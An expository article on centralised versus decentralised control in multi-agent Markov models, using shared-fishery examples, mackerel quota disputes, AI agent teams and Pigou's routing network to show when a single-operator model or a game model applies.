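# Central and decentralised control in multi-agent Markov models: one operator maximising a total, or agents with their own utilities

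## The models: one decision-maker or several

Multi-agent Markov models describe several decision-makers, or agents, acting step by step in a shared environment that changes in response to their actions. Examples include fishing boats on one lake, cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse and trading programs in a market. Researchers in economics, control engineering and artificial intelligence may ask how well the whole system could do if a single operator chose everyone's actions to maximise a total, or what happens when each agent chooses its own actions for its own ends. The answers can differ greatly even when the environment and the agents are the same.

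Here, an agent is anything that chooses its own action at each step. An operator is a single decision-maker that chooses actions for all the agents, or only for those it controls.

### One decision-maker

The basic model, the Markov decision process (MDP), has a single decision-maker. It consists of a set of states $S$ (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$, the number the decision-maker receives for that step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward are assumed to depend on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The fish stock of a lake can serve as the state if next year's stock depends only on this year's stock and catch. If the age of the fish matters too, the state has to include their ages.

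A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ denotes the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

Since rewards arrive at every step, perhaps for ever, comparing policies requires some way to boil a stream of rewards down to one number. The usual choice is the expected discounted sum, here simply the utility:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

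The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at the next step counts for 0.9 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ in two ways. It can measure how much the decision-maker cares about later rewards, or it can be the probability that the process continues after each step. They illustrate the second with a Mars rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 after every move, which makes $\gamma$ 0.95. They also stress that $\gamma$ is part of the objective, not a parameter for tuning an algorithm, so changing it changes the problem.

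The value function $V^{\pi}$ assigns to each state the utility of starting there and following $\pi$. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

There is one such equation for each state, with the values as the unknowns. For the best achievable value $V^{*}$, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's actions:

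$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big]$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example that can be solved by hand, in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the rightmost cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best move from the middle cell is right, so its value is $V(M) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V(M)$, which gives about 0.976. $V(M)$ appears on both sides because after a failed step the agent faces the same problem one step later. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left cell.

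Every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in a given state. No other policy does better from any starting state (Littman, 1994, *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In many games against an opponent, no policy is best whatever the opponent does. A stationary policy is still enough to achieve the best guaranteed result, but the player may have to randomise, as in rock, paper, scissors.

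### Several decision-makers

A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, keeps the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of an MDP. Garrido-Merchán compares the two models symbol by symbol and identifies two changes. The action becomes a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, with one entry from each of $n$ agents, who all choose at the same time. Three agents with six actions each have $6^3 = 216$ joint actions. The reward becomes a list, $R_1(s,a), \dots, R_n(s,a)$, with one number for each agent.

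Each $R_i$ depends on the whole joint action, so one boat's catch today may fall because another boat is working the same water. The agents also affect each other through the state: today's joint catch sets the stock that everyone finds tomorrow. If the agents follow stationary policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ and randomise independently, each of them has a Bellman equation of its own:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \cdots \pi_n(a_n \mid s)\Big[ R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

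When each of $n$ agents has its own reward, there are $n$ value functions, and each depends on all $n$ policies. A change that raises $V_1$ may lower $V_2$, so "the best joint policy" has no meaning until someone decides how to weigh the agents' values. Two cases are easy. If all the agents receive the same reward, their value functions are identical, so there is only one to maximise. If there are two agents and one's reward is the negative of the other's (a zero-sum game), each can aim for the best result it can guarantee against the other. Most situations of interest are neither, and game theorists call them general-sum.

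The operator's model turns the list back into one number. In a joint-action MDP a single operator chooses the whole joint action and maximises an aggregate utility, by default the sum of the agents' utilities. If all the agents discount at the same rate, the sum can move inside the expectation:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

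The operator faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are joint actions and whose reward is $\sum_i R_i(s,a)$. This MDP has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. Treating the problem this way requires a common discount factor and an objective that is a sum, possibly weighted, of the agents' utilities. An operator who wants to maximise the worst-off agent's utility, for example, cannot simply add up the agents' rewards at each step.

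### What "centralised" runs together

The usual labels, centralised for the operator's model and decentralised for the game, combine answers to three separate questions: who chooses the actions, whose utility the choice should maximise, and who sees what. Central learning, as Albrecht and colleagues describe it, trains one policy for a whole group of agents. The policy chooses every agent's action, is trained on a single reward instead of one per agent, and takes all the agents' observations as input.

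The modeller has some choice over whether a system has one decision-maker or several. Albrecht (2021), in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, imagines a power plant with 1,000 control variables. One controller could set them all, or an engineer could divide them into manageable shares among several agents. The set of joint actions is the same either way. Dividing control does not by itself give the agents separate interests, since they could all still work to maximise the plant's total output. Taxi drivers who choose their own routes also share a goal if they pool their fares, but they have separate goals if each keeps the fares they collect.

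Agents that share a goal and agree on a plan beforehand can still do worse than a single operator if each sees different information. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a victim is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and two rescuers each receive a private signal that is right 80% of the time before choosing a door. Together they score 10 if both find the victim, −10 if both enter the empty room, and a penalty if they split up. An operator who saw both signals would send both rescuers through the likelier door and score 6 on average. If the penalty is −2, rescuers who each follow their own signal average 5.36. If it is −20, the best they can do is ignore the signals and always enter the same prearranged door, which averages 0. Because the rescuers share one utility, the whole loss comes from neither seeing the other's signal.

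The general model of such cases is the decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) defines it by adding to the MDP a set of agents and, for each agent, observations whose probabilities depend on the joint action and the new state. All the agents share one reward. An agent's local policy maps the history of its own observations to an action, because a single observation may give little information about the state. A single decision-maker could replace that history with a running estimate of the hidden state, but when there are two, each must also predict what the other will do, which depends on observations it has never had. Bernstein and colleagues call their subject "centralized planning for distributed agents". One planner may write all the local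 policies in advance, but the agents act separately at each step, so "centralised" can refer to the planning, the acting, or both.

If the agents have separate rewards as well as separate observations, the model is a partially observable Markov game. The table compares the four models.

| Model | Other names | Who chooses | Utility to maximise | What the chooser sees | What counts as a solution |
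|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-action MDP | Multi-agent MDP | One operator, for everyone | The aggregate | The full state | An optimal joint policy |
| Team problem with local information | Dec-POMDP | Each agent, for itself | One utility that all share | Its own observations | The best combination of local policies |
| Markov game | Stochastic game | Each agent, for itself | Its own | The full state | A stationary equilibrium |
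| Partially observable Markov game | Partially observable stochastic game | Each agent, for itself | Its own | Its own observations | An equilibrium in policies that depend on observation histories |

Three either-or questions would allow eight combinations, but an operator needs a single number to maximise, which rules out the two that pair an operator with separate utilities. An operator with an incomplete view is a familiar single-agent model, the partially observable MDP (POMDP). That leaves agents who share a utility and all see the state, but choose separately. The best total they can reach is the same as the operator's, though Garrido-Merchán warns against reading too much into this. If two agents score only when they send the same symbol, "always send 0" and "always send 1" are both optimal plans, but the agents score nothing if each follows a different one.

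### Best response and stationary equilibrium

Albrecht (2021) points out that "each agent maximises its own utility" is not a well-posed problem in a Markov game, because an agent's utility depends on the other agents' policies. Without knowing those policies, nobody can check whether a given policy maximises the agent's utility.

Game theorists therefore start from the best response. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that gives agent $i$ the highest utility while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$. When those policies are stationary, finding one is a problem already met, because agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP. Its transition probabilities come from averaging over what the others will do:

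$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The same averaging gives its reward. The other agents are now part of the environment, and their actions have known probabilities. This holds only while their policies stay fixed. If they are also learning and changing their policies, agent $i$'s MDP changes from one episode to the next.

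A stationary equilibrium is a list of stationary policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others from every state. Economists call it a Markov perfect equilibrium. The best-response condition applies even in states that play would never reach in equilibrium, so no agent can deter the others from deviating with a threat it would not want to carry out. Only the equilibrium policies have to be stationary, but no agent can gain by deviating to a policy that uses memory of past play, because against stationary opponents it faces an MDP, where memory gives no advantage. Policies with memory can also form equilibria. Some of these use tit-for-tat, a well-known policy that copies the other agent's last move.

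The prisoner's dilemma, a game with one state and one step, illustrates the definition of equilibrium. Two agents each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either action, since it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, with a total reward of 2. An operator maximising the total would have both agents cooperate, for a total of 6. Equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, so it need not maximise the total.

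If all agents receive the same reward, their interests do not conflict. Any optimal joint policy is then an equilibrium, since an agent who could gain by deviating would raise the common utility above its maximum. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. Suppose the shared reward is 0 if two agents both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and −5 if they differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because an agent who switched alone would lower the reward to −5.

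### Where the models come from

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the game for two players with opposed interests and proved that both have stationary optimal strategies. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Stochastic game*, every step of Shapley's games carried some chance that play would end. This is the second reading of the discount factor above. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi proved that general-sum games also have stationary equilibria. Littman's 1994 paper brought the model into reinforcement learning. Littman argued that other agents can only be a fixed part of the environment in an MDP, and called this view of the world "solipsistic". The paper defined the game generally, with a reward function for each agent, but solved only the two-player zero-sum case. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman regretted not having used the older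 name and noted that Shapley's results came four years before MDPs, which makes the MDP a restriction of the game rather than the model that the game extends.

The cooperative branch is more recent. In Boutilier's 1996 multi-agent MDP, the agents share one reward and all have the same information. Bernstein and colleagues kept the shared reward but let the agents have different information, which makes the model a Dec-POMDP. When the number of steps is fixed and smaller than the number of states, an algorithm can solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size. For a Dec-POMDP with the same limit on steps and two or more agents, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

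## A shared fishery solved both ways

Two agents fish the same pond, which is either full or empty at each step. When the pond is full, an agent earns 2 if it restrains itself and 3 if it overfishes. The probability that the pond is empty at the next step is 0 if neither agent overfishes, 1/2 if one does, and 1 if both do. When the pond is empty, both agents earn 0 whatever they do, and the pond is full again at the next step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

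This is a complete Markov game, small enough to solve by hand, first for the operator and then for the two agents choosing separately.

### What each way of fishing is worth

Take any pair of stationary policies. Let $r$ be one agent's expected reward in a full pond, and $p$ the probability that the pond is empty one step later. An empty pond is worth $\gamma$ times as much as a full one, since the agent earns nothing and waits a step. If $V$ is the agent's utility from a full pond, the Bellman equation is

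$$V = r + \gamma\big[(1-p)\,V + p\,\gamma V\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{r}{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma p)}.$$

When $p = 0$, this reduces to $r/(1-\gamma)$, the value of a constant reward $r$. Otherwise, the factor $1+\gamma p$ accounts for lost time, because an average of $p$ steps of waiting follow each step of fishing.

If both agents restrain themselves, each gets $2/0.1 = 20$. If both overfish, the pond alternates between full and empty, and each gets $3/(0.1 \times 1.9) = 15.79$. If only one overfishes, $p = 1/2$, so the overfisher gets $3/(0.1 \times 1.45) = 20.69$ and the other gets $2/(0.1 \times 1.45) = 13.79$.

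| In a full pond | Chance it is empty next | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Only agent 1 overfishes | 1/2 | 20.69 | 13.79 | 34.48 |
| Both overfish | 1 | 15.79 | 15.79 | 31.58 |

An agent that overfishes alone gains 0.69 over joint restraint and lowers its neighbour's utility by 6.21. The four utilities have the same order as the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, but here most of the harm comes later, through the state of the pond.

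### The operator's plan

The operator has both agents restrain themselves, which makes a full pond worth 40 to it and an empty one 36. We can check that this plan is optimal with the Bellman optimality equation. If the operator let one agent overfish for a single step, it would collect 5 now and face an even chance of a full or empty pond next, for a total of $5 + 0.9 \times 38 = 39.2$. Letting both overfish gives $6 + 0.9 \times 36 = 38.4$. Both totals are below 40, so no other plan does better.

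The answer depends on the operator's patience. With $k$ agents overfishing the total is

$$\frac{4+k}{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma k/2)},$$

and joint restraint beats both alternatives exactly when $\gamma$ is above 1/2. At 1/2 all three totals equal 8. Below it the operator would have both agents overfish, so central control does not protect the fish by itself.

### The equilibrium

Now let each agent choose for itself, and suppose the other overfishes a full pond with some fixed probability $q$. The agent faces an ordinary MDP, so it only has to compare always overfishing with always restraining. Overfishing is better when

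$$\frac{3}{1+\gamma(1+q)/2} > \frac{2}{1+\gamma q/2},$$

which simplifies to $1 + \gamma q/2 > \gamma$. That holds for every $q$ and every discount factor below 1. Overfishing is therefore the only best response to any stationary policy, and the game has one stationary equilibrium, in which both agents overfish and the total is 31.58. Greater patience narrows the advantage of overfishing but never removes it.

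To see where the operator and the agents part ways, start from joint restraint and consider a single act of overfishing. It brings the culprit 1 more today. It also adds 1/2 to the chance of an empty pond tomorrow, and an empty pond is worth 18 to each agent where a full one is worth 20. The expected loss, discounted by one step, is $0.9 \times 1/2 \times 2 = 0.9$ for each agent. The culprit compares 1 with 0.9 and overfishes. The operator compares 1 with 1.8 and does not. (An agent with a concern weight, one that counted part of the other's reward beside its own, would count a cost somewhere between the two.)

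If the other agent already overfishes, an agent has even less reason to restrain itself. The other agent will empty a full pond half the time, so the pond is worth only 13.79 to an agent that restrains itself, and overfishing loses that agent 0.62 instead of 0.9.

An agent gains 1 by overfishing and loses 0.9, so a somewhat different pond would give a different result. If an emptied pond took two steps to refill, each agent would lose 1.71 from one act of overfishing. Joint restraint would then be a stationary equilibrium without an operator, though joint overfishing would remain one too. The two models give different results when an agent's gain from an act is greater than the harm to that agent but less than the total harm to all agents.

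It also matters whether the environment recovers regardless of what the agents do. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) has a two-state game in which it does not. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, which means giving up $c$ to provide the other with a benefit. The benefit is $b_A$ in the good state and smaller in the bad one, and the next state is good only if both cooperate. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate in the good state, defect in the bad one". An agent that defects in the good state collects $b_A$ once, and then the bad state lasts for ever, because neither agent will cooperate to leave it. Cooperating yields $b_A - c$ at every step, so the rule is a stationary equilibrium whenever $\gamma > c/b_A$. The pond has no such deterrent because it refills after one step whatever the agents do, so restraint there needs policies that depend on who overfished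 earlier.

### The fish war

The pond has only two states and two actions. In the standard economic model of a shared fishery, the stock and the catch can take any size, and both solutions still have exact formulas. Levhari and Mirman (1980) devised the model in *The Great Fish War* with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. They looked for a stationary equilibrium, with the stock of fish as the state.

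Let $x$ be the stock at the start of a season and $c_1$, $c_2$ the two agents' catches. The remaining stock, $s = x - c_1 - c_2$, grows to $s^a$ by the next season, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. For example, with $a = 0.5$, a stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5, then to 0.71. An agent's reward is the natural logarithm of its catch, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. The discount factor is $b$, which was written $\gamma$ for the pond.

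Guess that every agent catches a fixed share of whatever stock there is. Then 1% more fish today means 1% more catch today, about $a$% more next season, $a^2$% more the season after, and so on. Since rewards are logarithms, an agent's utility from a stock $x$ must have the form $A \ln x + B$, with

$$A = 1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}.$$

An agent choosing its catch $c$ therefore maximises $\ln c + abA \ln s$, apart from a constant. At the best catch, a little more fish now is worth exactly what it costs later:

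$$\frac{1}{c} = \frac{ab}{1-ab}\cdot\frac{1}{s}.$$

The operator's condition has a 2 on the right-hand side, because fish left in the water raise both agents' later catches and the operator counts both. This is the 0.9 against 1.8 of the pond again. Combining each condition with $x = 2c + s$ gives the share of the stock that stays in the water:

$$\text{operator: } \frac{s}{x} = ab, \qquad\qquad \text{equilibrium: } \frac{s}{x} = \frac{ab}{2-ab}.$$

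Both policies take fixed shares of the stock, as guessed. In equilibrium, each agent saves a share $ab$ of the fish its rival leaves, whereas a sole owner saves the same share of the whole stock. The agents therefore save less in total than a sole owner would.

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, the operator leaves 45% of the stock and the two agents in equilibrium leave 29%. The stock is steady when $x = s^a$, so with $a = 0.5$ the steady stock equals the share left, 0.45 under the operator and 0.29 in equilibrium. The steady total catch is 0.2475 a season under the operator and 0.206 in equilibrium. The largest sustainable catch is 0.25, which requires leaving half the stock. The operator leaves slightly less because it discounts the future.

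The transition explains why the agents end up there. Suppose the operator has run the fishery for years and then hands it over with the stock at 0.45. In the first season the agents catch 0.319 between them, well above the old 0.2475. They catch 0.257 in the second season, still slightly above the old level, then 0.230 in the third and 0.218 in the fourth. The catch eventually settles at 0.206. Over the whole future each agent loses about 1.04 in utility compared with the operator's plan, whatever the initial stock. That is equivalent to giving up roughly a tenth of its catch in every season.

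An agent with a concern weight between 0 and 1 would leave a share between 29% and 45%. Threats can help too. Cave (1987) found in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* that strategies that react to past catches can make all the players of the fish war better off.

### The length of the game and the number of agents

The equilibrium is also the limit of what agents do in games with a known last season, so it is not an artefact of the infinite horizon or of the guess that catches are fixed shares. If the two agents split the remaining fish in the last season, they leave 18% of the stock one season earlier, 25% two seasons earlier and 27% three seasons earlier, and the share approaches 29% as the last season gets further away. Fesselmeyer, Mirman and Santugini (2013), in *Strategic Interactions in a One-Sector Growth Model*, prove the same kind of convergence in an extended version where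 two agents can also invest in the growth of the stock they share. There the agents consume more and invest less than a planner would choose for them. They attribute the over-use to a dynamic externality, meaning that one agent's use today reduces what the others will find later.

With $n$ agents, adding up the catches gives the general formulas, which Rettieva, in *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems*, derives in a version with natural mortality:

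$$\text{operator: } \frac{s}{x} = ab, \qquad\qquad \text{equilibrium: } \frac{s}{x} = \frac{ab}{n-(n-1)ab}.$$

The operator leaves the same share of the stock in the water however many agents there are, and divides the same total catch among them. In equilibrium, the share left shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With the numbers above, five agents leave 14% of the stock and catch a total of 0.121 a season in the long run. Ten agents leave under 8% and catch 0.070, about a third of what two agents catch.

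The equilibrium can also divide the catch badly. Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, let one country value fish more than the other by multiplying the logarithm of its catch by a larger number. If one country's multiplier is 3 and the other's is 1, the operator gives the first country three quarters of the catch. In equilibrium the two catch equal amounts, because a country that cares more about fish now also cares more about fish later, and the two effects cancel when it chooses its own catch. Expected growth in demand makes the outcome worse. If one country's demand is expected to rise, the operator has both countries fish less today to build up the stock. In the game that country still cuts its catch, but its rival fishes more because it expects less to be left.

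### Fisheries with collapse, entry and exit

The operator sometimes leaves no more fish in the water than separate countries would, and may even leave none. Walker, Weikard and Richter (2015), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact*, added a risk of permanent collapse that grows as the fleet leaves fewer fish. With this risk, the best catch is no longer a fixed share of the stock, and the model had to be solved numerically. When the stock grew slowly and the countries were impatient, the best plan was to fish it out before it could collapse, which the paper calls pre-emptive depletion. This happened even when all the countries acted as one, though over a narrower range of growth and discount rates than when one country broke away.

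Whether the danger of depletion made countries more willing to cooperate depended on which payoffs Walker and colleagues counted. When they counted only long-run payoffs, a country that broke away and triggered depletion ended with nothing, and full cooperation could hold among any number of countries. When they also counted the fish that country caught while the stock was running down, full cooperation held only between two countries, and only with a low discount rate and a slow-growing stock. The second method is more convincing because that catch is the reason to break away.

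The fish war's ranking of cooperation and competition also assumes a fixed number of agents and no fishing costs. Hartwick's *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria* (1980) lets harvesting costs depend on the stock and lets boats enter and leave. Both the cooperative and the competitive regime then have several equilibria, and Hartwick concludes that one cannot say in general that competition leads to too many boats and too few fish.

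### Fish that move between regions

*Centralized and competitive extraction of distributed renewable resources on networks* (de Feo, Fabbri and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible remedy, giving each agent its own waters, when fish can swim out of them. The fishery is a network of regions. Some regions have one agent each, with exclusive fishing rights, and the rest are reserves. Fish migrate along the links, none die on the way, and growth depends on the total stock. Time is continuous, with a discount rate $\rho$ in place of the discount factor, so a higher $\rho$ means less patience.

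The operator has every agent take the same fraction of the total stock, wherever its region lies. Neither the total catch rate nor the long-run stock depends on the shape of the network or the number of agents $f$. The operator holds the stock at the level where one more unit of fish would add growth at the rate $\rho$, as it would in a single lake.

In the game, exclusive rights do not stop over-use, because a fish that an agent spares may swim to a rival. When rewards are logarithmic, the result is stark: each agent on its own takes the fraction of the stock that the operator would allot to all of them together. The total catch rate is $f$ times the operator's, and the long-run stock is lower whenever $f$ is above 1. The loss in total utility is

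$$\frac{f}{\rho}\,(f - 1 - \ln f),$$

which contains nothing about the network, the growth of the fish or the initial stock. For two agents it is as if each gave up about a quarter of its catch at every moment, against a tenth in the fish war with the numbers above. The two results are consistent. As seasons become shorter, $ab$ approaches 1 and the loss in the fish war turns into this formula. With $a = 0.5$ a depleted stock recovers quickly, which limits the damage.

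The independence from the network rests on the assumption that growth depends on the total stock. De Feo and colleagues defend this assumption for species such as salmon, which gather in a few spawning grounds and then spread out again, and note that nobody has an explicit solution for fish that reproduce separately in each region. Their equilibrium also needs migration into the fished regions to be fast enough that none of them runs out of fish, and each growth law works only with a matching reward function. Within those limits, the network still determines where the fish are, so the placement of reserves changes which regions are rich in fish but not the total stock.

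## Deciding which model a system calls for

The pond is worth 40 to an operator and 31.58 to two agents who choose separately. Which figure to expect depends on who controls the agents and what they could do instead, and the pond's states, transitions and rewards don't include either of those facts. Three questions, asked in order, are usually enough to decide.

### The tests

The first question is whether one party can bind every agent's action. A party binds an agent if the agent carries out the party's plan even when the agent, or the person it acts for, would prefer something else. A pond owner who employs both crews and can replace them has this power. A scientific body that recommends a catch or a navigation app that suggests a route does not. If one party can bind every agent, the operator's model applies, or the team problem if the agents must act on separate observations.

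Where nobody has that power, the choice of model depends on whether any agent, or the person it acts for, would gain by changing its policy and is able to change it. The gain can be checked by holding every other agent to the operator's plan and computing the remaining agent's best response. In the pond, an agent gains by overfishing while the others follow the plan, so the plan would not last. If an emptied pond took two steps to refill, the agent would not gain, and the plan could last without an operator. A fishing robot with a sealed program cannot switch to overfishing, however much its owner would profit. If owners can reprogram their robots, the owners are playing a Markov game through them.

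The last question is whether the system affects anyone outside the operator's control. Outsiders who respond, for example by moving their boats or changing their route, belong in the model as agents. Those who only bear the effects don't change the operator's calculation, but the total it maximises omits them. For example, one firm might set several shops' prices to maximise joint profit and ignore the shoppers.

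A bad outcome alone does not show which model a system calls for. A single operator with a discount factor below 1/2 also overfishes the pond, so a depleted stock does not prove that separate agents depleted it.

| System | Can one party bind every action? | Who would gain by changing policy, and could? | Who is affected but outside control? | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake with a sole owner | Yes, the owner | Nobody, as long as the owner can replace the crews | Perhaps people who live by the lake | Joint-action MDP |
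| Fish stock that several states share | No | Each state, by raising its own catch | Every other state | Markov game |
| One company's AI agents on one task | Yes, the company | Usually nobody | Owners of the websites and services that the agents use | Joint-action MDP, or a team problem if the agents see different things |
| AI assistants that serve different users | No | Each user, by changing the assistant's instructions | Every other user | Markov game, usually with partial observation |

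### Fishing states and sole owners

A coastal state has authority over fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore, so it can act as the sole owner of a stock that stays inside that zone, but many stocks do not. According to *International fisheries agreements* (2024), Munro was the first to add strategic interaction between countries to the standard fishery model, in 1979.

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic is a current example. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, advises on the total catch. It recommended just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, up from just under 174,000 for 2026 (Jonassen, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, 2026). NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the new figure as an 11% cut in the catch. Both reports can be right only if the states were already taking about 395,000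 tonnes, more than twice the amount advised for 2026. A forecast that treated the advice as an operator's plan would have predicted less than half the catch.

No authority can impose a single plan on all the mackerel fleets. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), Russia set its own 2026 quota at 67,548 tonnes, nearly five times its 2004 quota. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission responded by capping Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. It also barred other members' vessels from refuelling boats that carry more than this or taking fish off them at sea. These measures change the game between the fleets by making overfishing more expensive for Russia.

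A model that wrongly treats a game as a single operator's problem can seem correct at first. In the fish war, when the operator hands control to two separate agents, the total catch stays above its old level for two seasons, but the stock falls immediately from 0.45 to 0.36. The error can therefore be detected earlier from the stock than from the catch.

The reverse mistake is to model the agents as competitors when one operator already controls them. A pond owner who expects the two crews to compete may accept 31.58 as the most the pond can yield, or pay inspectors to prevent a conflict that an instruction would end. Worse, the owner may pay each crew by its own catch and so create the competition. The owner can check by ordering both crews to restrain themselves. If the total rises to 40 and stays there, the owner controls both crews and the single-operator model applies.

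### One company's agents and many users' assistants

When a company sets a team of AI agents to work on one task, it writes their instructions, chooses their tools and can stop or replace any of them. None of the agents has a client of its own. If the agents fail, it is probably because they know different things, like the two rescuers with private signals.

Engineers who mistake such a team for a game add bidding, voting or penalties, and the failures continue because the agents' interests already coincided. Engineers who mistake it for a joint-action MDP assume that every agent knows what the others are doing, and two agents then rewrite the same file, or each leaves a job to the other. Engineers can distinguish a team problem from a game by giving every agent all the information and one agreed plan. If the failures stop, it was a team problem. If they continue although the agents are capable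 of the task, the agents may have different goals, for instance because the company scored each on its own output.

The company does not control everyone its agents affect. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention programs that have knocked small code-hosting websites offline while competing to download training data for language models. The sites' owners can block such programs, so a model of the downloads needs to include the owners as agents.

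Willis and colleagues also describe a case in which nobody has overall control. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share a service that slows down for everyone when total demand is too high. Each assistant can send requests aggressively or hold back. The assistants are anonymous to one another and cannot negotiate. They act too fast for users to approve each request, so users can steer them only through general instructions. The case resembles the pond, with a responsive service in place of a full pond.

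Even if one developer built every assistant, the developer is not the operator, because each assistant acts for a user who can rewrite its instructions or move to a competitor. Suppose the developer tests copies of a restrained assistant together, sees a good total and releases it. As in the pond, a restrained agent does worse than an aggressive one beside it, and users who notice the difference will copy the aggressive setup. The developer's error then appears after release, as demand that climbs from month to month. When Willis and colleagues simulated this kind of imitation, larger groups settled into low-welfare equilibria in which selfish instructions dominated.

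A provider that puts all requests into one queue and chooses the order in which to serve them controls the actions that matter, so a game model would understate how well the service could run.

### An operator that controls some of the cars

Often one party can control some agents but not the rest. A simple example is the economist Arthur Pigou's two-road network, which *Fighting for Routes* (2023) uses to study competing route planners. One road always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes $x$, the fraction of all cars that use it. The drivers choose once, so this is a Markov game with one state and one step, and utility is the negative of travel time.

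The second road never takes longer than the first, so drivers who choose for themselves all use it, and every trip takes 1. An operator would minimise the average time, $x \cdot x + (1-x)$, by setting $x = 1/2$. Half the cars then take 1 and the other half take 0.5, so the average is 0.75.

Now let an operator control a fleet that makes up a share $\phi$ of the cars and minimise the fleet's own total time. The other drivers all use the variable road. If the fleet puts $y$ of its cars there too, its total is

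$$y\,(y + 1 - \phi) + (\phi - y),$$

which is lowest at $y = \phi/2$. The fleet sends half its cars down the slow road, whatever its size, because its operator counts the delay that fleet cars cause one another. The fleet's cars then average $1 - \phi/4$ and the other drivers $1 - \phi/2$, so the others save twice as much time per car as the fleet does.

| Fleet of half the cars | Cars on the variable road | Fleet average | Others' average | Overall average |
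|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimises its own total time | 3/4 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| Minimises everyone's total time | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A fleet that minimises everyone's total travel time can reach the optimum by controlling only half the cars, but all its cars take the slow road, and the other drivers arrive in half the time. Its passengers would save time by leaving the fleet, so the arrangement lasts only if they cannot leave or do not mind the longer trip.

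Treating partial control as full control also gives a wrong forecast here. If the fleet's operator followed the plan for all cars and sent half of its own down each road, it would expect an average of 0.75 but get 0.8125, because the other drivers would not follow the plan.

Fleets can have other aims. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) defines a fleet's objective by the weights it gives to its own travel time and to human drivers' travel time, and includes a malicious fleet that tries to make the humans' journeys as long as possible. On Pigou's roads, the most harm such a fleet could do is to send all its cars down the variable road, which returns everyone's travel time to 1. It could do more harm on other road layouts. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) studies two routes on which a coordinated fleet replaces some of the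 human drivers, for example a tenth, and shows that the humans may benefit or may be systematically worse off, depending on the fleet's strategy.

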